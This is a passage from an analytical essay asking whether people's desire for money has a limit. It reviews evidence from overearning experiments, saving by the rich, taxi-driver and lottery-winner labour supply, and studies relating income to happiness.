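This is poor evidence that people come to want earnings for their own sake. People who valued a pile of chocolates for itself would have been less happy under a cap, and a reminder that they couldn't eat them all should have made little difference. They would probably also have worked more when each noise earned six times as much. The high earners predicted their appetites fairly well, guessing only half a chocolate too low, but they didn't use the prediction. The most likely explanation is that they didn't stop to plan and worked out of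 habit for as long as they could bear to, which is sensible when pay is low but wasteful when it is high.

A consultant's blog post, Aubrey Daniels' *Overearning another reason not to believe everything you read in the newspapers*, objects that the experiment is too narrow to support conclusions about working life. The objection has some force, because participants had only one five-minute session to earn, with little to do but listen to music, and might have learned to stop sooner if they had played ten times. Careers last long enough for people to learn this, but workers seldom have their unused earnings taken away, as participants did, so it is harder for them to notice that they have earned too much.

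### Why the very rich go on saving

Mindless accumulation explains long hours better than it explains large fortunes, because a fortune grows without its owner working. In the standard life-cycle model, people save while they work and spend their savings in old age. A seventy-year-old with $1 billion and twenty-five years to live would have to spend $40 million a year to use it up, even if it earned no return, and few people that rich try to. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000), Christopher Carroll argued that no model in which people save only for their own or their heirs' future consumption fits the richest households.

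His solution was to let wealth enter utility directly, beside consumption. A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that in the last year of life a person divides their resources between spending an amount c, which is worth −1/c to them, and keeping an amount w, which is worth log(w + 100). The last unit spent then adds 1/c² and the last unit kept adds 1/(w + 100). The best division makes these equal, so

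w + 100 = c².

| Total resources | Spent | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 32 | 11 | 21 |
| 320 | 20 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is Carroll's. Someone with 10 units or fewer keeps nothing, because the first unit of wealth is worth less than the last unit of spending. Beyond that point, the value of spending falls faster than the value of wealth, so richer people keep a larger share. Only the benefit from consumption has a ceiling here, so a rich enough person always wants more money but has almost no use for more goods.

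Carroll did not claim to know why wealth would have this value. People might regard accumulation as an end in itself, or unspent wealth might bring them power or social standing. The equation is the same in both cases. If people want wealth for power or standing, money is still a means to an end, and whether they ever have enough of it depends on whether they can have enough power or standing.

The wish to leave bequests seems to explain only part of why people hold on to wealth. Michael Hurd, in *Savings of the Elderly and Desired Bequests* (1987), found that retired Americans with children ran down their wealth no more slowly than those without. His sample was of ordinary retirees, so it is weak evidence about billionaires. Wojciech Kopczuk's *Bequest and Tax Planning* (2007) is more relevant because it used the estate tax returns of wealthy Americans. Those who died after an illness of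 months or years left taxable estates 15 to 20 percent smaller than those who died suddenly, apparently because they had rushed to arrange their affairs to avoid tax. They cared about their heirs but had put off giving the money away until they knew they were dying. Kopczuk concluded that the desire to hold on to wealth while alive outweighed the desire to pass it on, though some may have delayed because they disliked thinking about death.

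Control of a firm could explain much of the rest. A founder who sells shares to pay for a yacht also gives up votes, and an entrepreneur who can't borrow enough has to reinvest profits to grow. Research on Norwegian households by Andreas Fagereng and colleagues (2019) suggests that much of the saving by the rich is passive. Excluding capital gains, the rich saved about the same share of their income as other people. They saved more overall mainly because their assets rose in value and they didn't sell. A founder whose shares double in price becomes much richer without deciding to accumulate anything, so the size of a fortune is weak evidence of how much its owner wants money.

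### Wanting money without liking it

The neuroscience of reward offers a possible mechanism for why some people might keep pursuing money that no longer benefits them. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting, the pull that makes an animal pursue a reward, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will starve beside a full dish, but they still make the facial expressions associated with enjoyment when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. Berridge and Robinson see the reverse in addicts who crave a drug without much enjoying it.

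The evidence for money is much thinner. In a 2007 experiment by Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues, people squeezed a handgrip harder for a pound than for a penny, even when the picture of the coin appeared too briefly for them to see. Money can therefore drive effort without conscious thought, but these people would presumably also have liked the pound more. Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv did separate wanting from liking in *Lusting While Loathing* (2010). People who had just failed to win a prize would pay more to get it than people who had won, but were also more willing to trade it away once they had it. However, the prizes were goods rather than money, and the effect came from a single disappointment.

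The pleasure people take in money itself is hard to measure. A researcher can judge how much a rat likes sugar by watching its face as it swallows, but a person's pleasure at a payment includes thoughts about what the payment will buy. Convincing evidence that people want money for its own sake would come from following the same people as their wealth rose and finding that they worked as hard as ever for each further sum but enjoyed both receiving and spending it less and less.

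### Some people are greedier than others

Most of these theories describe people in general, but people differ a great deal in how much they want. In *Dispositional Greed*, Terri Seuntjens and colleagues (2015) developed a short questionnaire with statements such as "One can never have too much money". People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, as they would if greed were a single trait, and their scores were fairly stable over time. Any theory that everyone is insatiable has to explain why many people disagree with such statements. High scorers have only reported that they never have enough, and nobody has tested whether a very large sum would satisfy them.

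People's behaviour partly matches their greed scores. In *When Enough Is Not Enough* (2020), Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues used tasks like Hsee's and found that greedier people overearned more. Working until tired therefore doesn't fully explain overearning, unless greedy people also tire later. But greed doesn't seem to be mainly a love of money for its own sake. Seuntjens and colleagues (2016) surveyed Dutch adolescents and found that the greedier ones spent more, saved less and were more often in debt, which is the opposite of what a miser does.

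## Whether people say they want more, and when they stop working for it

Greed questionnaires show that some people want more than others, but not whether anyone's desire has a limit. One way to find out is to ask people how much money would be enough.

### Choosing a prize

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people in 42 samples from 33 countries how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". People answered by choosing a prize in a hypothetical lottery, with the same chance of winning whichever prize they chose. Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that people might otherwise name a low figure because they imagine the long hours or the crimes it would take to get a high one. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the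 one before, and the largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that fewer than a quarter of people chose the $100 billion, the amount someone who always wants more should choose. In 86 percent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less.

The share of people who chose the maximum ranged from 8 percent in one country to 39 percent in Indonesia, and was under 20 percent in Britain. According to Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022), the maximum was more popular in countries where people accept inequality and put the group before the individual, although few people chose it in China, which fits that description. A country's level of economic development made no difference. Within countries, those who chose the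 maximum tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence, while education and socioeconomic status mattered little.

The result is stronger than it first looks, because people didn't have to do anything more to get the bigger prize. Someone who took $10 million gave up another $99.99 billion that they could have handed to their children or to a hospital. But the choice was hypothetical, so they lost nothing by turning the money down, and they may have wanted to seem modest. They may also have answered the literal question about what an ideal life requires, rather than which prize they would accept. And some who chose the maximum may have wanted it for others, since people who chose it were more likely than the rest to say they would use the money to help people.

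Ten million dollars is strictly a limit on what a person wants, but for someone who earns $50,000 a year it is two hundred years' pay. A person who never gets near this limit will behave just like a person who has none. The limit is also consistent with most of the economics of scarcity, because scarcity only requires that people want more than they have.

Another difficulty is that people who name $10 million are predicting what they would want if they were much richer. Easterlin (2001), in *Income and Happiness*, argued that people predict this badly because they assume their aspirations will stay the same, when in fact aspirations grow with income. The little that is known about people who already have such sums fits this argument. The psychologist Michael Norton, who had surveyed millionaires, told *The Atlantic* in 2018 that at every level of wealth they tended to say they would need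 two or three times as much to be perfectly happy.

### Ten goods and a moving target

Easterlin is an economist best known for arguing that long-run growth doesn't make countries happier. His paper *Building a Better Theory of Well-Being* (2003) compares how people born in the same years answered American polls in 1978 and 1994. Interviewers showed people a list and asked which items were part of the good life as they saw it, and which they already had. Ten of the items were consumer goods, ranging from a house, a car and a television to a swimming pool and a vacation home.

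| Age in 1978 | Goods owned, 1978 and 1994 | Goods wanted, 1978 and 1994 | Gap, 1978 and 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 1.7, then 3.1 | 4.4, then 5.6 | 2.7, then 2.5 |
| 30–44 | 2.5, then 3.2 | 4.3, then 5.4 | 1.8, then 2.2 |
| 45–59 | 3.0, then 3.2 | 4.4, then 5.0 | 1.4, then 1.8 |

On average, people came to own 0.8 more goods and to want 1.0 more. In the youngest group, the share who wanted a vacation home rose from 26 to 47 percent, though only 3 percent ever had one. Easterlin concluded that new material wants arise about as fast as people satisfy old ones. The method doesn't show wants rising for everything, however. Among those in the youngest group who wanted children, the average number they had rose from one to two over the same years, but the number they wanted barely changed, from 2.3 to 2.4.

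The oldest group doesn't fit this reading well. Its members gained only 0.2 goods, yet the number they wanted rose by 0.6, so something besides their own purchases must have raised their wants, perhaps advertising or what the neighbours had bought. The youngest group gained 1.2 more goods than the oldest, but its wants rose by only 0.6 more. People with more than twelve years of education gained 0.5 more goods than the rest, and their wants rose by 0.4 more. These comparisons are rough, but in both, wants rose by less than one for each extra good.

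People's wants can grow with their possessions and still be satisfied eventually, as long as the wants grow more slowly. Suppose someone owns two goods and wants five in total. If each purchase raises the number they want by one, they will always be three short, but if it raises that number by only half, they will own all eight goods they want after six purchases.

Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the survey data Easterlin had used, including all 11,865 respondents over sixteen years. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. Bain criticizes the earlier analyses for using selected subsets of the data, and for using education as a stand-in for income when respondents had reported their actual income. Easterlin's own work after those analyses partly supports the new results.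 Plagnol and Easterlin (2008), in *Aspirations, Attainments, and Satisfaction*, found that better-educated people wanted slightly more of the ten goods than others did, but the difference in how many they owned was larger, so they came closer to having what they wanted.

By Bain's account, one of the two main objections from economists who reviewed the reanalysis was that ten goods can't cover everything people want. This is fair, and it weakens the claim about richer people most, because someone who owns all ten counts as having no unfulfilled wants even if they long for a yacht. Bain replies that nobody criticized Easterlin for the short list, and that only about half of the respondents said they wanted "a lot of money", which would buy things that weren't on it. That reply helps, but people who don't list great wealth as part of the good life may still want a somewhat higher income.

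The other objection was that insatiability is a founding principle of economics, and that overturning it takes very strong evidence. Yet one journal editor, himself an economist, told Bain that very few economists believe in literal non-satiation. Bain calls this dishonest, given what students read in textbooks. But the editor has a point, because economists use local non-satiation in their proofs, and this assumption is much weaker than the textbook claim that wants are unlimited. The surveys are evidence against the textbook claim, but much weaker evidence against local non-satiation.

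### What a raise does to working hours

Stopping work is a separate test, and it is easy to misread because a raise has two opposing effects on how much people work. When pay goes from $20 to $25 an hour, an hour off costs $25 in lost earnings instead of $20, which is a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. The raise also makes workers richer, so they can afford more time off, which is called the income effect.

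How the two balance depends on how the benefit of money rises with the amount. Suppose three people each work 10 hours a day at $20 an hour, find every hour equally unpleasant, and spend all their daily earnings, c. The first person's benefit from spending c is log c and the second's is −1/c, each multiplied by a constant that makes 10 hours the best choice at that wage. The third wants $200 a day and no more. All three then get a permanent raise to $25 an hour.

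| Benefit from money | Hours after the raise | Daily earnings |
|---|---|---|
| log c | 10 | $250 |
| −1/c | 8.9 | $224 |
| Fixed target of $200 | 8 | $200 |

The second person works less but would still gain from every extra dollar, so shorter hours don't prove that someone has enough money. Only the third person has a set-point, and the evidence for it is that their earnings stay the same when their rate of pay changes.

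Temporary raises provide a cleaner test because one day of high pay hardly changes a worker's lifetime wealth, so the income effect is tiny. A worker who can save should therefore work longer on high-paying days and rest on low-paying ones, while a worker with a daily earnings target should do the opposite.

### Taxi drivers

Taxi drivers suit this test because they choose their own hours and their pay varies from day to day. Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cab Drivers*, found that drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour, as if they stopped once they had earned a target amount. Juechems and Summerfield offered this behaviour as evidence of learned financial set-points.

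Enough errors in the recorded hours will make it seem that drivers work longest when pay is low, because researchers calculate hourly pay by dividing the day's earnings by those hours. If a driver makes $200 in 8 hours and the record wrongly shows 10, the day looks both longer and worse paid than it was. Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using other drivers' pay on the same day, but something like a holiday can affect both what drivers earn and how long they want to work.

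Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, used records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when pay was higher, whether or not they could have expected the higher pay, and few showed a strong tendency to work less. New drivers whose hours responded least to pay were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed learned to adjust their hours more. They had good reason to, because a driver who stops at a fixed earnings target works long shifts on slow days and goes home early on busy ones.

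A driver with an income target needn't be satiated on reaching it. In the model that Farber tests, falling short of the target hurts more than beating it pleases, so each dollar is worth 1 + α below the target and 1 − α above it. Suppose α is 0.2, the target is $200, each hour is more tiring than the last, and the driver works 10 hours at $20 an hour. At $24 an hour, the driver stops after 8 hours and 20 minutes, with exactly $200. At $30, the driver again works 10 hours and earns $300. Money beyond the target still has value, so the driver will work past the target if the pay is high enough.

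Some evidence of income targeting remains in the large data sets. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, used New York's 2013 taxi trips to study whether the timing of earnings within a shift affected when drivers stopped. For a driver finishing a trip after eight and a half hours, 10 percent more in total earnings raised the chance of stopping by 3 percent. If the extra money had come in the last hour, the chance rose by 10 percent, and if it had come in the first four hours, the chance rose little or not at all. Thakral and Tô infer that drivers have a target but keep revising it, absorbing about 40 percent of a surprise in earnings within an hour and about 90 percent within four. This differs from a bodily set-point such as the one for water, which doesn't rise after a large drink.

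Dupas and Robinson (2013) found that bicycle-taxi drivers in Kenya became abruptly more likely to quit for the day once they reached an earnings target, which depended partly on how much cash they needed that day. This is the case most like thirst, because the need for cash is a real deficit that goes away once the driver has earned the money, at least until the next bill.

Not all poor workers stop when they reach an income target. Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026), in *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers*, tossed a coin for each of 109 sellers of a Stockholm street paper, most of them homeless. The winners got an extra 10 kronor, on top of the usual 40, for every copy sold by mobile payment during one issue. They sold about 21 percent more copies, whereas sellers with a fixed monthly target would have sold about 20 percent fewer. Much of the increase came from the biggest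 seller. Without that person, the estimate halves and is no longer clearly above zero, but a fall of 20 percent is still well outside the margin of error. Before the experiment, the method used in the early taxi studies had made these sellers look like strong income targeters, which is a good reason to distrust that method.

Ekman and colleagues also describe an experiment in an Indian market, in which a researcher's accomplice overpaid vendors. The vendors worked as long that day as they otherwise would have, although the windfall should have made them stop earlier if they were working toward a daily earnings target. Thakral and Tô point out that working hours would also stay the same if the target adjusted within hours.

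### Lottery winners and shorter working weeks

Lottery prizes isolate the income effect because they make the winner richer without changing the hourly wage. In *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (2001), Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote surveyed Massachusetts lottery winners whose prizes were paid yearly. Winners cut their earnings by about 11 cents for each dollar of yearly prize money. People who won $15,000 a year worked about as much as before, but those who won $80,000 a year worked clearly less.

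Later studies used official records of many more lottery winners. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish winners' annual earnings fell by about 1 percent of the prize. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (2024), Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found a drop of about 2.3 percent of the prize among American households. At those rates, a $1 million prize lowers earnings by $10,000 to $23,000 a year. For many households, that means working fewer hours or retiring earlier, but not giving up work altogether.

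Winners who keep their jobs aren't necessarily insatiable, since money isn't the only reason to work, and a million dollars doesn't replace a whole career's pay. People work gradually less as prizes get larger, but these averages don't seem to show a level of wealth at which they stop working.

Permanent raises have a similar effect. Farber cites an estimate that, after two lasting fare increases, New York drivers cut their hours by about 2 percent for each 10 percent rise in pay. Hours have also fallen across whole countries as pay has risen. Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, in *The Times They Are Not Changin'* (2007), estimated that full-time workers in the industrial countries worked roughly 3,000 hours a year in 1870, and between half and two-thirds of that by 2000. Timo Boppart and Per Krusell, in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2020), found that hours fall by a little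 under half a percent a year across countries and over the long run.

If hourly pay grows by 2 percent a year, it doubles in 35 years. Over that time hours fall by about 15 percent and earnings rise by about 70 percent, so people take most of the gain as goods and the rest as leisure. A worker on the log c curve wouldn't have cut hours at all, and one on the −1/c curve would have cut them by 29 percent. The historical decline lies between the two, and on both curves more money is always better. At this pace a 40-hour week would take about two centuries to shrink to Keynes's fifteen hours.

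Unions and governments also shortened the working week, so the fall in hours isn't due only to a taste for leisure. American hours, however, changed little after the Second World War, and Alexander Bick, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and David Lagakos found in *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (2018) that in the richest countries well-paid people work as long as badly paid people, or longer. If the income effect were bringing rich people closer to having enough, they should work the shortest hours.

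Most of this behaviour looks like people putting a price on their leisure. People with a price will work another hour if the pay is high enough, whereas people at a set-point won't. The Kenyan drivers come closest to having a set-point, but it lasts only a day. For wealth, the best candidates for a set-point are the sums that people chose in Bain and Bongiorno's lottery, because they named them in advance, as a set-point theory requires. Researchers would still have to follow people who reach their sum to see whether they stop there or name a larger one.

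## Whether more income keeps making people feel better

People who want more money and get it may still be no better off. Whether extra income eventually stops improving wellbeing depends partly on which kind of wellbeing researchers measure. Evaluative wellbeing is how people judge their lives as a whole, and experienced wellbeing is how they feel from moment to moment. The best-known claim in this field, that happiness stops rising with income at $75,000 a year, concerns only experienced wellbeing.

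### The $75,000 plateau

*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. They also answered yes or no to questions about their feelings the previous day, such as whether they had felt a lot of enjoyment, worry or stress.

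Households with more than $120,000 a year stood 0.23 of a step higher on the ladder than those with $90,000 to $120,000, who stood 0.23 of a step higher than those with $60,000 to $90,000. But people in the top two bands felt about equally good day to day, while those in the third band reported less enjoyment and more sadness and worry. If the top two bands are equal, daily feelings must have stopped improving somewhere below $90,000, and the famous $75,000 figure is the midpoint of the third band.

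Kahneman and Deaton suggested that income beyond this point no longer helps people do the things that most affect how they feel, such as avoiding pain and spending time with people they like. This would fit the theory that reward is the relief of need, because money would stop helping once it had relieved every need it could.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, looked for a similar plateau in how people evaluate their lives and found none. In 98 countries, they compared how steeply wellbeing rose with the logarithm of household income below and above $15,000 a year. If money mattered less to people whose basic needs were met, the slope should usually have been flatter above that income. It was steeper in 61 countries and flatter in 37.

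But $15,000 is a low threshold for a claim about satiation, and the evidence on high incomes was thin. Stevenson and Wolfers's curves for the 25 most populous countries left out the richest tenth of each population. They also used a 2007 American poll in which only eight people had incomes above $500,000 a year. All eight called themselves very happy, compared with 35 percent of those with less than $10,000. Stevenson and Wolfers noted that their results needn't conflict with the $75,000 plateau, because they had not measured daily feelings.

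### Satiation points around the world

In *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* (2018), Jebb, Tay and colleagues found a plateau in life evaluation, using Gallup interviews with 1.7 million people. They fitted splines, which are curves made of joined pieces, to estimate the income at which each measure stopped improving. Worldwide, this was $95,000 for life evaluation, $60,000 for positive feelings and $75,000 for negative ones. The figures for life evaluation varied widely by region.

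| Region | Life evaluation stops rising at | Respondents above that income |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | $35,000 | 1.1% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $40,000 | 0.3% |
| Eastern Europe and the Balkans | $45,000 | 1.0% |
| Western Europe and Scandinavia | $100,000 | 2.5% |
| Northern America | $105,000 | 10.0% |
| Australia and New Zealand | $125,000 | 1.9% |

To get the amounts in the table, Jebb and colleagues divided each household's income by the square root of the number of people in it. For a family of four, $105,000 in the table therefore means a household income of $210,000 a year.

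The last column explains much of the disagreement with Stevenson and Wolfers. In most regions, only one or two people in a hundred have incomes high enough to reach the plateau, so a curve that leaves out the richest tenth can't show it.

The plateau is also fragile because so few respondents had incomes that high. Gallup asked for monthly income, so anyone who gave a yearly figure by mistake would seem twelve times richer. The median income in the sub-Saharan sample was about $3,300, and a typical person who made this mistake would appear to have almost $40,000, which is where the plateau begins. If one respondent in 300 did so, these people could make up half of those above that point. Jebb and colleagues checked for misreporting by comparing Gallup's incomes with official figures for the United States, Australia and Hong Kong. The match was reasonably good, but none of these places is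 poor.

The estimate also depends on the number of knots in the curve. For negative feelings in Western Europe, the curve levelled off at $95,000 with six knots and at $50,000 with four. Jebb and colleagues chose four because the more flexible six-knot curve seemed to be fitting noise. This is a sensible reason, but the choice nearly halved the estimate.

In several regions, life evaluation was lower above the satiation point than at it. Worldwide, it fell from 7.58 to 7.40 on the ladder. According to Ray, in *Being Too Rich Can Hurt Your Chances at Happiness*, the researchers suggested that heavier workloads and greater responsibility might be to blame, rather than the money. Part of the fall may also be a statistical artefact, because a fitted curve tends to peak where chance has pushed the scores up, so the average beyond the peak tends to be lower even if higher income doesn't lower life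 evaluation.

### Asking people how they feel right now

For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) signalled people's phones at random moments and asked "How do you feel right now?", because yesterday's feelings are hard to remember accurately. People answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", which conveys more than a yes or no. He collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults.

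Average feelings improved in a straight line with the logarithm of income, and the slope was almost the same below $80,000 (0.109) as above it (0.110). Life satisfaction also rose without a plateau. The participants were volunteers with a median age of 33, so they didn't represent the country, but their incomes closely matched the census. Sampling bias could have produced such a straight line only if it had distorted the results in a particular way across incomes.

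Killingsworth suspected that the earlier plateau came from the yes-or-no questions, because someone who had a pleasant day and someone who had a wonderful one would both answer yes. In the studies that found a plateau, well over 80 percent of answers from people with higher incomes were at the top of the scale for positive feelings, compared with only 5.5 percent of answers in his own data.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the problem together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. Their paper, *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), started from the idea that both results were correct. If nearly everyone gets a perfect score on a test of happiness, the test mostly measures unhappiness, just as a memory test that is easy for healthy people measures dementia. The plateau should then appear in Killingsworth's data too, but only among unhappy people.

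To check, they ranked the people within each income band by average happiness and compared the scores at each rank across bands. The 15th percentile, for example, is the score that 15 percent of people in a band fall below. The table shows how many points each score rises on a 100-point scale when income doubles, calculated from their slopes.

| Percentile of happiness | Gain per doubling, up to $100,000 | Gain per doubling, above $100,000 |
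|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 15th | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 25th | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 35th | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Among roughly the least happy fifth, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then almost stopped rising. Among people of middling happiness it rose steadily, and at the 85th percentile of happiness it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The plateau at the bottom and the acceleration at the top roughly cancelled out in the average, which is why Killingsworth had seen a straight line.

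Killingsworth and colleagues suggested that money can't relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement, heartbreak and depression. The need-based view may therefore be partly right. Money seems to reduce suffering up to a point, but richer people also report more enjoyment, and that had not levelled off within the range of the data. However, the joint analysis compares different people at different incomes and doesn't follow unhappy people as their incomes rise. It also provides little evidence about the very rich, since only about 400 participants had household incomes above $500,000.

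### What a logarithm implies

A straight line against the logarithm of income means that

wellbeing = a + b × log(income),

where a and b are constants. Going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds b × log 2, and so does going from $500,000 to $1 million. The second step takes ten times as many dollars, so each dollar adds a tenth as much. The value of one more dollar is b divided by income, which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

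The joint paper gives a rough value for b. Median happiness on the 100-point scale was about five points higher at $250,000 than at $15,000. That income difference is about four doublings, so each doubling goes with about 1.2 more points.

| Household income | Points from a doubling | Points from an extra $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| $500,000 | 1.2 | 0.035 |
| $5 million | 1.2 | 0.004 |

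The last row assumes that the line continues far beyond most of the data. If it does, someone with $50,000 a year would need about $14 million a year to feel 10 points better. The logarithmic relationship can't continue past 100, the top of the scale, but this limit has no practical importance. A person who scored 60 on $50,000 would need about $300 trillion a year to reach it, more than the whole world produces.

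Killingsworth (2024), in *The Price of Happiness*, adds that the shrinking value of a dollar is misleading on its own, because high incomes are also much further apart. A 10 percent raise has the same value at every income. If a cook and a corporate lawyer each work 10 percent longer for 10 percent more pay, they benefit equally, although each of the lawyer's extra dollars is worth far less. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why income inequality in America is hurting collective happiness*, he argues that if the gains diminished for the wealthy, "we'd expect them to eventually stop chasing higher incomes".

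This may help explain why well-paid people in rich countries work such long hours, since a worker whose benefit rises with the logarithm of income doesn't cut back after a raise. It explains less well why billionaires keep trying to get richer. Another billion dollars would double the wealth of someone who has one billion, but the gain would be about one point out of 100, which is small for years of effort.

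### Headaches and weekends

Killingsworth reports a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 between income and happiness across income groups, but across individuals it is only 0.09 for feelings and 0.17 for life satisfaction. The group correlations are higher because averaging thousands of people cancels out the other influences on their happiness. If happiness and the logarithm of income both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.09 means that the richer of two randomly chosen people is happier about 53 times in 100.

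Kahneman and Deaton compared income with other influences on the same people. The table shows each association as a multiple of the association for high income. In their data, people with high incomes had about four times the income of the rest.

| Circumstance | Positive feelings yesterday | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weekend | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| Being married | 0.66 | 0.32 |
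| Caring for an adult | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Headache | −4.45 | −0.78 |
| Day spent alone | −7.13 | −0.75 |

A fourfold difference in income affects positive feelings slightly less than a weekend does, and less than a quarter as much as a headache. But the higher income is there every day, so on these figures a person would need about 82 headache days a year to lose as much enjoyment as it brings. Income had a stronger association with life evaluation, measured on the ladder, than any of the other circumstances did. People who say that money hardly matters may be describing feelings, while people who say it matters a lot may be describing life evaluation.

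In Killingsworth's 2021 data, feelings improved more than four times as steeply with income among people who considered money important as among those who didn't. Low earners were happier if they thought money unimportant, and high earners if they thought it important. These results don't show that caring about money makes it more rewarding, since people who have spent money without enjoying it may decide that it is unimportant.

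People's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74 percent of the association between income and feelings. Killingsworth told CBS News that control probably matters more than "simply buying more stuff". This is plausible, but a good mood may also make people feel more in control.

### Millionaires and the Forbes 400

Ordinary surveys include too few rich people to show whether happiness keeps rising with income at the top. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) uses two commercial surveys, each of about 2,000 millionaires, from 17 countries. In the first, people worth $3 million to $8 million were no more satisfied with their lives than those worth $1.5 million to $3 million. Those worth $8 million to $15 million were slightly more satisfied, but above $15 million the difference was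 too small to be sure of. In the second survey, only people with more than $10 million were happier than those with $1 million to $2 million.

All these differences were small. Average satisfaction ranged from 5.79 to 5.97 on a seven-point scale in the first survey, and average happiness from 7.72 to 8.03 on a ten-point scale in the second. Millionaires who had earned their money were slightly happier than those who had inherited it or married into it, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

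In the second survey, the researchers also asked how much more wealth people would need to be one point happier. The most common answer, given by 37 percent, was that no increase would change their happiness. Some of them may have had enough, while others may have thought that no realistic sum would help. The researchers then asked those who had named an increase, and had rated their happiness at 8 or below, how much they would need to reach a perfect 10. The most common answer was ten times their current wealth, and answers didn't differ reliably between richer and poorer millionaires. Michael Norton, one of the researchers, mentioned a smaller multiple to *The Atlantic*, two or three times. The tenfold answer fits the idea that people's goals rise as they get richer, but it excludes those who had said more money wouldn't help.

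In *Money and Happiness: Extended Evidence Against Satiation* (2024), Killingsworth compared his own participants with two wealthy groups. One came from a 2018 study of millionaires and the other from a 1985 survey of people on the Forbes list of the richest Americans, according to The Independent's *Money can really buy you happiness, especially if you’re a billionaire*. Both groups were significantly happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year, BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reported.

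Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that life satisfaction averaged just above 4 out of 7 for people on low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthiest groups. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people earning $70,000 to $80,000 was nearly three times the gap between those middle earners and people on low incomes. These figures suggest that life satisfaction continues to rise with income well beyond the middle of the range.

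However, the groups differ in much more than money. Killingsworth asked Americans, mostly young adults, about their income between 2009 and 2015, and 37 percent of them were married. The first millionaire survey asked people in 17 countries about their wealth in 2012. Most were middle-aged or older, and 79 percent were married. More than a third had personal incomes below $50,000, so they would have counted as low or middle earners in Killingsworth's sample. The Forbes group was 49 people from the 1983 list who were willing to answer. The life satisfaction questions were similar but not identical, and small changes in wording or in the way people give their answers can shift an average.

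Age and marriage probably explain only a small part of the gap, judging by how weakly marriage predicted ladder scores in Kahneman and Deaton's data. A bigger concern is that most of the increase lies between samples, where the effects of money are mixed with the effects of switching surveys. Knowledge at Wharton's figures imply that the wealthy groups scored roughly 1.4 points above middle earners, whereas the wealth bands within the first millionaire survey were all within 0.18 points of one another.

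The 1985 study is a fairer test because it compared the very rich with average earners from the same areas. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, people worth more than $125 million were somewhat happier than their neighbours, but the effect was small. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that the very rich are happier than average, but the claim that they are much happier depends on the joined samples. None of these surveys tracked how the very rich felt during the day, so they can't show whether experienced wellbeing also keeps rising.

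### Happier, but not at work

Killingsworth's newest study, from November 2025, used more than 1.8 million reports from nearly 30,000 employed Americans to compare happiness at work with happiness outside it. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *More money makes people happier but not at work*, people with higher personal incomes were happier outside work, but for most people happiness at work stayed flat or fell slightly as pay rose. The exception was people earning $200,000 to $600,000, about the top 3 percent, who were the happiest at work, perhaps because they had more control over their work.

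People whose other household members earned more tended to be happier, both at work and outside it. This suggests that more money still benefits people, but that earning it has drawbacks such as longer hours and more stress. Someone could therefore be right to turn down a promotion even if more money would still make them happier. Comparisons of high and low earners may also understate the benefit of money itself, because high earners' feelings also reflect the strain of earning it.

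### Lotteries and cash transfers

Richer people could also be happier for reasons unrelated to spending. Donnelly and colleagues cite research in which happier people went on to earn more, and richer people rank higher among their neighbours. Lottery winners get their money by chance, so studying them helps separate the effect of money from the effects of personality and work.

Early lottery studies were small. Donnelly and colleagues describe a 1978 comparison in which 22 winners were no happier than other people and took less pleasure in ordinary activities. In a 2007 study, 137 winners were under more mental stress in the year of the win but felt slightly better two years later.

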